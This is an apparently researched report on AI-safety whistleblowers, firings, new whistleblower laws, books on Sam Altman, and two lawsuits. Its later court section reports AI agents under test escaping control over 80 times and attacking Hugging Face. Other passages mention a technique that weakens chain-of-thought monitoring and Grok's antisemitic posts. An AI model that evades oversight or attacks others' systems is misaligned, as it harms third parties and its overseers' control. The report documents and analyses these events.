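Saunders told the senators that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in the company, and anyone who signed had to keep the agreement secret. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back former employees' vested equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. The signature does not prove that he read the clause, but it makes his denial less convincing. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

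The Right to Warn letter came out about two weeks later. Much of the criticism of OpenAI in mid-2024 may therefore have been old complaints that people had only just become free to voice, so its timing is poor evidence that the company had suddenly become more careless.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the contracts required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. US securities rules forbid companies to impede reports to the SEC, so this accusation, unlike one about a hasty launch, clearly describes something illegal. The SEC is not known to have ruled on it.

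Several senators also asked OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels, in a letter that cited Vox and was published by Senator Schatz's office. Another letter to Altman, from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, cited the Times story in which Kokotajlo had appeared. Letters like these put pressure on a company to answer, but they are not corroboration, because their footnotes lead back to the same few articles.

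Employees still faced the threat of dismissal after the contracts ended. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one unnamed person and could not establish what had leaked. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says the company had given him an official warning for sharing his security memo with the board. Both accounts could be true, since a company may be quicker to investigate leaks by an employee who has already annoyed its managers.

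### The lawsuit and the dismissals of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued it and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal, describes his allegations. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly for its chatbot Grok. He alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to company leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

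The Reuters report does not connect these allegations to any particular release of Grok. Kim's lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An engineer would be more likely to talk about danger, but the lawyers had to present a safety complaint as one about illegality, because California's general whistleblower law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

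OpenAI's dismissals that autumn are harder to judge. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had parted with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. A week later the three addressed the bodies that oversee safety at the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

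*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also reports each employee's explanation of the firings. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the testing group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

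In a statement on 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It told Fortune there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not specify the violations.

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Talking to an outside auditor and opening an executive's email are both ways of handling information, so the reasons Korbak and Wang say they heard fit OpenAI's description. Korbak and Wang have first-hand knowledge of those conversations, while Balesni's explanation concerns the company's motive, which he can only infer. Outsiders don't have the text of the policies or the dates of the alleged breaches, and they don't know whether OpenAI had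 tolerated the same conduct in others. The investigation's report would presumably contain much of this.

There may be a link to a launch decision. On 1 September, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information had reported concern that a technique behind the model might make it harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Korbak had worked on finding the cause of this problem. The three deny leaking the concern. Somebody evidently had this concern before the launch, but neither Chan nor Forlini reports that any of the three asked OpenAI to delay the release.

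### What the law protects

Toner told the senators in 2024 that existing whistleblower protections might not apply to AI safety concerns, because few of the practices that worried insiders were illegal. California narrowed this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly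 updates on their response to the person who used it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it protects the same employees when they report a breach of the law. An employee with good reason to think a company released a model in violation of its framework may therefore be able to report the release as illegal, whereas in 2024 they could only have accused the company of breaking a promise.

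Even so, SB 53 would have helped few of the people in the earlier disputes. Google's reviewers worried that Bard would give dangerous advice, which might injure people one at a time but would hardly count as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's testers expected GPT-4o to pass. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper or to an auditor such as METR. Kim lost his job before it took effect.

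Federal law has changed less. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report security flaws that could let someone steal an AI system. It would also protect those who report dangers to the public that a company fails to address. Both protections would apply even if no other law forbids the flaws or dangers reported. Saunders's evidence about theft would have fit these terms well. But in September 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described federal lawmakers as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage on AI.

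### Who speaks and what it costs them

Some of these people risked or gave up equity to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and told the Times he had been prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Sacrifices like these show that people are sincere, but they are much weaker evidence that their claims are true, because a sincere person can be wrong about what a chief executive knew.

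Others found new careers, often with organisations that share their views. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct rival of OpenAI, within weeks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named Kim its president the week before he sued, and he filed three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt it most. Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays and founded an investment firm. Toner, by contrast, had helped to found her research centre at Georgetown University in 2019, before she joined OpenAI's board. She now leads it, according to her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). New employers may reward people for having spoken, but most of these jobs also suit people who already cared about AI safety.

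Prior beliefs probably matter more than money. Kokotajlo complained to Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was marginalising people focused on the safety of AGI. Leading researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought these people exaggerated the danger, according to the same article. People who join a safety team tend to take the danger seriously already, so they are more likely than the average engineer to regard a launch as reckless. But they also examine the models most closely, so their worries deserve more weight than a random employee's.

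These employees also may not see the final decision. Mitchell told the senators that staff who work on responsible AI are "usually left out of the room" when companies make critical choices. She added that such work rarely earns promotion, because nobody can prove that it prevented a disaster. The insiders most willing to speak about launches may therefore know a lot about the warnings but little about how leaders responded. The executives who do know have rarely volunteered an account.

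The large share of critics who came from OpenAI also calls for caution. Eleven of the thirteen people behind the Right to Warn letter were current or former OpenAI staff, but Kokotajlo helped to organise it and presumably approached people he knew. The letter therefore cannot show that OpenAI was more careless than Google, Anthropic or xAI.

By autumn 2026, employees could voice general fears about AI much more easily. According to Solender, several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly echoed Coxon's warning. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City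 hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the City Council in October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

Employees can warn about extinction without disclosing company secrets, but an account of a launch meeting almost certainly discloses some. Audiences also reward warnings about extinction far more than accounts of meetings. Named insiders are therefore much more likely to tell the public what they fear about AI than what happened before a release, so the shortage of accounts of releases is only weak evidence that the releases went smoothly.

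### Verdict on the named witnesses

Very little of this testimony is about identifiable launches. Toner named two, the India test and GPT-4o. Kim's suit is about Grok, but not about any known release of it.

Toner did not say that anyone had warned Microsoft against the India test. She mentioned concerns inside OpenAI about GPT-4o that the press had already reported. Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned about Grok, and any emails or messages he sent could prove it.

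Kim says his warnings reached Ba, a co-founder. But according to the suit, Musk wanted safety tests, so it is unclear whether he heard that Ba was refusing the tests. Toner did not say whether the concerns about GPT-4o reached Altman.

Only Kim alleges that a named person overrode a warning. Saunders and Leike described a company that put products first, which makes an override more plausible but does not show that one happened.

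In her example from India, Toner blamed Microsoft for breaking the rule that required the safety board's approval. Neither she nor Saunders identified a rule that OpenAI broke when it released a model. Kim alleges that Ba disobeyed Musk's instructions, which may or may not have been written policy.

It is too early to say whether Kim was right. Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, while Kim still worked at xAI, and the company apologised. This resembles the discrimination his suit mentions, but he would also need to show that he had raised it beforehand. Saunders was right that AI systems would become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, but this was a prediction about the technology, not an objection to a release.

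## The books of 2025 and the New Yorker investigation of 2026

Two books published in May 2025 and a New Yorker article from April 2026 rely largely on interviews with people who were promised anonymity. People will often describe a meeting on those terms when they would never discuss it in public. All three works cover Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 and his return within a week, and readers can now check parts of them against sworn testimony.

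### How the authors worked

*The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025) is the first biography of Altman and, according to its publisher, draws on more than 250 interviews. *Sam Altman Biography*, an account of an interview with Hagey, reports that Altman disliked the project at first and that she prepared to write it without him. He later gave her several long interviews. The publisher says his dismissal and return demonstrated his "power to bend reality to his will".

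Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* puts OpenAI at the centre of a larger argument that a handful of global companies are creating a new age of empire and extracting what they need from poorer places. Hendrix, who interviewed her for the website Tech Policy Press, said the book drew on 300 interviews with about 260 people, along with correspondence and documents. Hao had covered AI since 2018 and, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI. She said the company promised for months to cooperate with the book but never did.

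Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent more than a year on their New Yorker article and spoke to more than 100 people. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the magazine's editor, David Remnick, said they had talked to Altman six times, and Farrow corrected this to more than a dozen. Their documents included seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel records that Sutskever had compiled for the board, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Sutskever's memo about Altman had 52 pages, and he testified that he had also written one about Greg Brockman, so the seventy pages probably combine the two memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz also drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs its rival Anthropic.

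The New Yorker investigation found no "smoking gun". It found a long series of mostly small deceptions, alleged by many people, and raised the question of whether someone with that reputation should control so powerful a technology. Remnick disclosed to listeners that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

The New Yorker employs fact-checkers, who check a story with the people in it before it appears. American book publishers usually leave that work to the author. Checking can show that a source stands by an account, and sometimes that others dispute it, but it cannot recover what people said in a conversation if nobody took notes.

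Farrow described one such scene to WNYC Studios. While Amodei was still at OpenAI, Altman called him and his sister Daniela into a room and accused them of working against him. They brought in the executive whom Altman had named as his source. The executive denied saying it, and Altman replied that he had never said it either. Farrow attributed this first-hand account to someone who was there. But the meeting took place more than five years before the article, people remember the gist of a quarrel far longer than the words, and two of the people in the room now run a competitor.

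Readers can easily miss how thin the sourcing for a scene is. In at least one passage, Farrow and Marantz narrated a private conversation as fact and noted in brackets that Altman did not recall it, so anyone reading quickly would assume it happened.

### What Sutskever confirmed and denied

The best test of Hagey's reporting came at Sutskever's deposition in October 2025. On 28 March 2025, The Wall Street Journal had published an extract from her book, with passages describing what he was thinking before and after the firing. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read him two of these passages and asked if they were true.

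In the first passage, Hagey wrote that Sutskever was waiting for a moment when "the board dynamics" would allow someone to replace Altman as chief executive. Sutskever confirmed this and said he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. In the second, Hagey wrote that the staff's reaction astounded Sutskever because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer, or to feel strongly either way.

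He also testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had. She was still right about his plan, presumably because he had discussed it with people who talked to her or to her sources. His expectations about the staff were harder for anyone else to know. She was right that he badly misjudged them, but someone along the way had exaggerated the misjudgement.

Sutskever had some reason to deny the second passage, because expecting applause for firing Altman makes him look naive. But he had just confirmed the first passage, which makes him look calculating, so his correction is probably honest. Two passages are too few to estimate how often Hagey is right, and Eddy chose them, presumably because they made Altman's dismissal look like a plot.

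### A data centre and a thousandfold error

The best-documented mistake in the three works is in Hao's book and does not concern the boardroom. She wrote that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than one thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents.

In her endnote, she divided the site's potential yearly water use by the residents' consumption in 2019. Google had told the Chilean government that the site could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. A government document listed the residents' consumption as 5,097,946 litres, which gives a ratio of 1,045. But the document's figures were in cubic metres, mislabelled as litres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres.

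| | In the book | With the right units |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, litres a year | 5,329,584,000 | 5,329,584,000 |
| Residents, litres a year | 5,097,946 | 5,097,946,720 |
| Each resident, litres a day | 0.16 | 159 |
| Data centre's use divided by residents' use | 1,045 | 1.045 |

The third row would have exposed the mistake, because nobody can drink, cook and wash with 0.16 litres of water a day, which is less than a glass.

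Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington and blogs about AI's use of water, noticed the problem in autumn 2025, about six months after publication. Masley (2025) wrote in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that he could not find Hao's document. He found another official figure, for a larger area with about 650,000 people. It implied about 230 litres per person per day, and he guessed that Hao had confused the units. She sent him her material in November, which confirmed his guess.

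On 17 December 2025, Hao (2025) published a correction that included an image of the mislabelled document, her new arithmetic and thanks to Masley. In the book, she now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She accepted that checking whether the numbers made sense would have prevented the error, and wrote, "I take full responsibility". Masley praised the correction the next day.

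Masley and Hao still disagree about how much too high the figure was. Masley had put it at 4,500 times rather than 1,000, because 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, and a Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used about a fifth of it. Hao declined to apply a discount, because researchers have not agreed on one and companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. The dispute is reasonable, and measurement won't settle it because Google halted the project. Masley's post also wrongly converts 3.8 million litres a day to 1.8 billion a year, when the total is about 1.4 billion. WIRED pointed out that even the corrected figure is large for a region in a long drought.

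Hao corrected a second passage, in which she had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had projected that amount for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. Their figure for water lost to evaporation was about an eleventh as large. The book now refers to water "use".

### What the error implies about the OpenAI chapters

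The mistake is weak evidence about Hao's reporting on OpenAI. She accurately copied a wrong number from an official document, and nobody has shown that she misquoted a person or invented a source. Still, official records can mislead a careful reporter. Hao has an engineering degree from MIT, so she was well able to spot the error.

The direction of the errors is more worrying, because both made AI companies look greedier, which suited the book's argument. Writers tend to check figures that contradict them more thoroughly than figures that help them, and the same may be true of anecdotes. A story in which Altman manipulates a colleague fits Hao's thesis as well as one in which a data centre drains a town's water, so readers should want a second source for it.

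Readers also cannot check the book's anonymous interviews the way Masley checked its arithmetic. He caught the error because Hao had printed her inputs in an endnote, so anyone could redo the sum. The lack of similar corrections to the chapters on OpenAI is therefore only modest reassurance, and most of it comes from the fact that OpenAI's executives know what happened and would gain from exposing a serious mistake.

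### Why the board fired Altman, in three versions

The authors largely agree about the events of November 2023 and differ about which ones mattered most.

Hagey emphasizes the struggle for power. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a podcast summary that its publisher labels as AI-written and human-edited, she describes a year-long dispute over who should sit on the board and occasions when the directors felt misled. Hao gives more weight to two executives' fears about the future. Fortune (2025) quotes her Atlantic article, in which Murati was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" and Sutskever did not want Altman's finger on the button. In Farrow and Marantz's account, the directors had lost faith in Altman's honesty because of many incidents that would each have looked minor on their own.

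Toner's account supports all three versions to some degree, and includes both a complaint about honesty and a fight over a board seat. She said in 2024 that all four directors who dismissed Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", according to Fortune (2024). She also said that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

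Sutskever's testimony complicates Toner's account. He called her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He also said he had discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, had supported it. So Altman was not alone in wanting her out and may have had some basis for telling others that he had support, although he could still have lied about what particular directors thought. A few weeks later Sutskever joined Toner in removing Altman. In hindsight, he thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

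The directors could have cast the same vote for different main reasons, so it may be a mistake to look for a single one. Hagey stressed the contest for control because she was writing about a man who gets his way, while the New Yorker's reporters were asking whether he could be trusted. None of these writers found that the board acted because of a particular model launch.

### The sources they share

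The three works also have less independent support than their combined total of more than 600 interviews suggests, since the authors probably interviewed many of the same people. Several sources recur:

- Sutskever's memo, itself largely Murati's evidence, which Hagey described and the New Yorker's reporters quoted.
- Murati's own complaints about Altman, which appear in all three.
- Dario Amodei and his sister. According to Fortune, Hao reported that they had described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Farrow and Marantz quoted Amodei's notes.
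- The directors who lost their seats, especially Toner and Tasha McCauley.

The remark about the button shows how one quotation can spread across several sources. It appeared in Hao's article in 2025, then in press coverage of the OpenAI Files, and Marantz repeated it on the radio in 2026 in slightly different words. Sutskever testified that he had thought it right to dismiss Altman, which is consistent with the remark but does not confirm its wording.

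Two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched the OpenAI Files website in June 2025. It gathers criticism of OpenAI's leadership and safety record, mostly from earlier reporting, and is useful as an index to the original articles. Because its compilers set out to collect concerns, its length reflects how much criticism has been published rather than how much is true. A remark that the site takes from Hao's book still has only one source, even if a journalist cites both.

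### How Altman and OpenAI responded

Shortly before the books came out, Altman wrote on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two forthcoming books, by Hagey and the technology writer Ashlee Vance. He said no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying to. He did not name Hao or identify a mistake. His praise for Hagey is awkward for him because her extract contained the claim that he had misinformed directors about which GPT-4 features the Deployment Safety Board had approved. Hagey later said he had not responded to the finished book.

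Altman engaged much more with the New Yorker. According to WNYC Studios, Farrow described a man who admitted to avoiding conflict and being a people pleaser, and who said he had changed. This partial admission makes it more likely that Altman did tell different people different things, but his explanation is also the most forgiving one. Farrow accepted much of it. He thought Altman often believes what he is saying at the time, and did not regard him as a villain. The title of Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, which came out about a week after the article, is much harsher than that judgement. Farrow also told Remnick that he felt "somewhat connected" to Altman, so a year of interviews may have softened his view.

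Replies to specific claims mostly disputed the meaning of events. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI's leaders had once discussed selling advanced AI to the highest bidder among rival powers, including China and Russia, and that some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI confirmed the discussion but said this was one of many ideas it had considered and that it came to nothing. When colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a table tennis champion, he said he had probably been joking.

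### Which kinds of statement have held up

Statements about documents have held up best. The New Yorker's description of Sutskever's memo matches his earlier sworn testimony, and nobody at OpenAI has called the memo a forgery. Reports that a meeting or discussion took place have also held up, such as those about discussions of the plan to sell AI.

Second-hand claims about someone's past are less reliable, but one that looked weak has since gained support. Sutskever's memo had repeated hearsay that the start-up investor Y Combinator pushed Altman out. Farrow and Marantz drew on several of the firm's founders and partners and on records from the time, and concluded that the parting was not entirely mutual. They reported that Paul Graham, a co-founder of the firm, had told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." In public, Graham has said only that the firm wanted Altman to choose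 between it and OpenAI. Altman says that Y Combinator never fired him and that he did not resist leaving. The rumour was partly right, but Graham is the main witness, and what he reportedly told colleagues differs from his public account.

After months of work, Farrow and Marantz found no evidence for the most widely repeated claims, which were allegations about Altman's personal life. Farrow had received close to a dozen calls from officials, investors and rivals passing them on, and many people in the industry treated them as common knowledge. Some of the people spreading them were intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of whom he had paid. Complaints about Altman's honesty were also widespread, but they were supported by messages from the time and by people who described their own conversations with him.

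The thoughts, feelings and exact words that works like these attribute to people deserve the most caution, especially when the person did not speak to the author. Hagey's line about cheering is the only such detail that its subject is known to have corrected under oath, but few of the people in these accounts have been questioned under oath about what was written.

### Verdict on the three works

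Sutskever and Murati took their warning about Altman himself to OpenAI's directors, who had the power to act on it. None of the three authors has shown that Sutskever or Murati asked the company to stop a release.

The directors acted on it, and then investors and staff forced them to reverse their decision. This was an override, but the decision was about who should run the company.

The authors found only one launch that broke a rule, Microsoft's test of Bing in India, which skipped the safety board's review. Their other claims about the board concern what Altman told colleagues about it, not releases OpenAI made without its approval.

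Nobody can yet say whether the warning was right. Many people who worked with Altman distrusted him, and there is good evidence that he gave some of them conflicting accounts. None of these works shows whether that made any OpenAI model more dangerous.

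## Court evidence: Musk v. Altman and California v. OpenAI

Journalists and authors can interview only people who agree to talk, but courts can order people to answer. The trial in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman and OpenAI began in Oakland in April 2026 and ended three weeks later, in May. California's case against OpenAI began on 16 November 2026. So far it consists of the state's accusations, and no witness has had to answer them under oath.

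### Why a case about a charity heard evidence on safety

Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breach of charitable trust, that is, of using a charity's assets for another purpose. He had given OpenAI $38 million over several years to help start it as a nonprofit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that a win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

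Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI gave up its commitments to open sourcing and safety and "enriched investors and insiders". He used the Bing test in India and the quarrel over GPT-4 Turbo to illustrate this change. He did not have to prove that either model was dangerous or find out who at Microsoft had approved the India test. Nobody reported learning from the trial who had approved it.

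### What sworn questioning added

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other and from outsiders, a process called discovery, and can question witnesses in depositions. A source can end an interview when a reporter asks an awkward question, but Ilya Sutskever could not walk out on OpenAI's lawyer, who got him to concede that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. Journalists might have published his memo anyway, but they probably would not have obtained that concession.

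A court order also overrides most private promises of confidentiality. When senators asked Helen Toner about OpenAI in 2024, she told them she was bound by confidentiality. In a deposition, she could not have refused to answer for that reason alone, although a judge can keep an answer from the public.

Rosie Campbell, the witness for Musk who described the India test, said under cross-examination that the approach to safety at xAI, Musk's own AI company, was probably inferior to OpenAI's. Her answer hurt the side that called her, so she very likely meant it. It was still an outsider's opinion, since nothing in the reports suggests that she ever worked at xAI. In his own lawsuit a month later, Devin Kim, who did work there, accused xAI of neglecting safety, but he has not yet proved it. Campbell's answer also damaged Musk's standing as a defender of safety more than his legal claim, because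 OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still have broken its founding promises.

Toner described the board's grievances against Altman both voluntarily and under oath. On the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, she said that he had not told the directors in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they learned of it on Twitter. She also said that he had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had misinformed them about safety processes. According to Toner, two executives she did not name came to the directors with complaints about him in October 2023 and sent screenshots.

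The reported parts of the trial evidence deal more with the two executives in Toner's podcast story than with any product. They were almost certainly Mira Murati and Sutskever, given Sutskever's testimony about the screenshots in his memo. His testimony supports this part of Toner's story, even though he had reason to play down his role in a failed dismissal. Toner's own deposition adds less. People who misremember an event usually misremember it the same way under oath, so the match between her deposition and the podcast shows only that she is consistent.

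Only one of the podcast grievances, the one about ChatGPT, concerns a particular launch. It is a complaint about candour, since Toner did not say that anyone had warned against the release. OpenAI treated ChatGPT as a modest research preview of technology it already sold to developers, so Altman may not have thought it worth telling the board about, and he could not have known how many people would use it.

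### What the public did not see

Courts usually let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, and the public sees only what lawyers file openly or choose to show in court. The extracts that jurors watched from the video depositions were picked because they helped one side or the other, so they aren't a representative sample of the testimony.

Legal advice has stronger protection. A company's requests for advice from its lawyers are privileged, as are the replies, and it can normally refuse to hand them over in any lawsuit. OpenAI could therefore withhold any email in which a company lawyer told Altman whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's review. It could probably also withhold the notes of the interviews that WilmerHale conducted for its new directors. The best evidence on the GPT-4 Turbo episode may therefore never come out, even at a trial.

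### What the witnesses stood to gain

Every important witness in Musk's case, with the possible exception of Campbell, had an interest in how OpenAI or Altman fared. Axios reported that Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about his own interests, raising OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he holds a financial stake, including the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion.

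| Witness | Interest | Evidence that went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI | None reported |
| Altman | Runs OpenAI and has stakes in companies that deal with it | None reported |
| Murati | Founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab | She had wanted Altman to stay, and called her criticism a matter of management |
| Sutskever | Founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but still held OpenAI equity and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers | He admitted relying on second-hand knowledge against Altman, and also stood by his wish to dismiss him |
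| Toner and McCauley | Lost their board seats when Altman returned | None reported |
| Campbell | None known, though Musk's lawyers called her | She thought xAI's approach to safety probably worse |

Sutskever gets richer if OpenAI's value rises, but his own company may find it easier to compete if OpenAI does badly. The legal fees are probably less of a concern than they sound, because companies often pay for a former executive's lawyers when he has to testify about his work for them. Some of his evidence helped OpenAI and some hurt it, so money doesn't easily explain it.

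Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman was describing the private wishes of the man suing him. The broad outline has wider support, since the founders fell out over control before Musk left the board in 2018. In the reports, the claim about the children relies on Altman's word.

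### What the verdict decided

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed with it and dismissed the case, including Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its purpose. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". That finding was about the deadline for suing, so her remark was not a judgement on OpenAI's conduct.

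The dates confirm that the verdict has little to do with safety. According to Michigan Public, the jurors evidently believed that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before he sued in 2024. The India test took place in 2022 and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, both after the jurors thought the time limit for his suit had begun to run.

OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". That may fairly describe Musk's motive, since he had launched xAI a year and a half before suing, but the jurors did not have to decide why he sued. They also did not decide whether Altman was honest, or whether OpenAI had skipped a review or kept its promises about safety.

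Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the case was "not over" and promised an appeal. No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. If Musk wins on appeal, he would most likely get another chance to argue about the charity, and the safety evidence might be presented again at a new trial. The outcome doesn't change how reliable the sworn testimony is, because a dismissal for lateness neither supports nor undermines what a witness said.

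### California's accusation is about testing

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but objects that OpenAI deliberately leaves them off or removes them while training and experimenting.

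News coverage can blur the difference between releasing a model and using it before release. Johnson (2026) wrote in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that OpenAI's culture had led it to "deploy" models with few or no technical guardrails, which most readers would take to mean a public release. The state is describing an attack on Hugging Face that happened while the agents' models were still experiments, so a launch review would have come too late to prevent it.

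California's suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and on a claim of public nuisance. It could change whether a company breaks a real rule when it breaks its own policy, a question that has recurred since the India test. A company's policy is not a law, but if a company tells the public that it follows the policy and does not, a court may find that it misled people, which can be illegal. According to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), Bonta said OpenAI had knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight "and misled the public about it".

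California wants money and an order that would change how OpenAI works, and the order would probably matter more. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted every misled customer as a violation, the total could be far larger.

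### Sorting the complaint's statements

Bonta's lawyers wrote at the start of the complaint that they alleged its facts "based on information and belief". Unlike in the Raine family's complaint, the phrase applies to every factual allegation, including those based on what OpenAI told the state, so readers have to check the source of each one.

| Statement | Origin | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
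| OpenAI lost control of its agents "over 80 times" in testing | OpenAI, to the attorney general's office | Admission, reported by the opposing side |
| OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | OpenAI | Admission |
| In the weeks before, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents were misusing other people's systems | The state's lawyers | Allegation |
| OpenAI broke its own policies, including the monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for | The state's lawyers | Allegation that internal records could prove or disprove |
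| OpenAI's culture put growth before safety | The state's lawyers | Allegation, and partly an opinion |
| AI may soon cause a catastrophic loss of control | Paul Christiano, a researcher and OpenAI director | Forecast |

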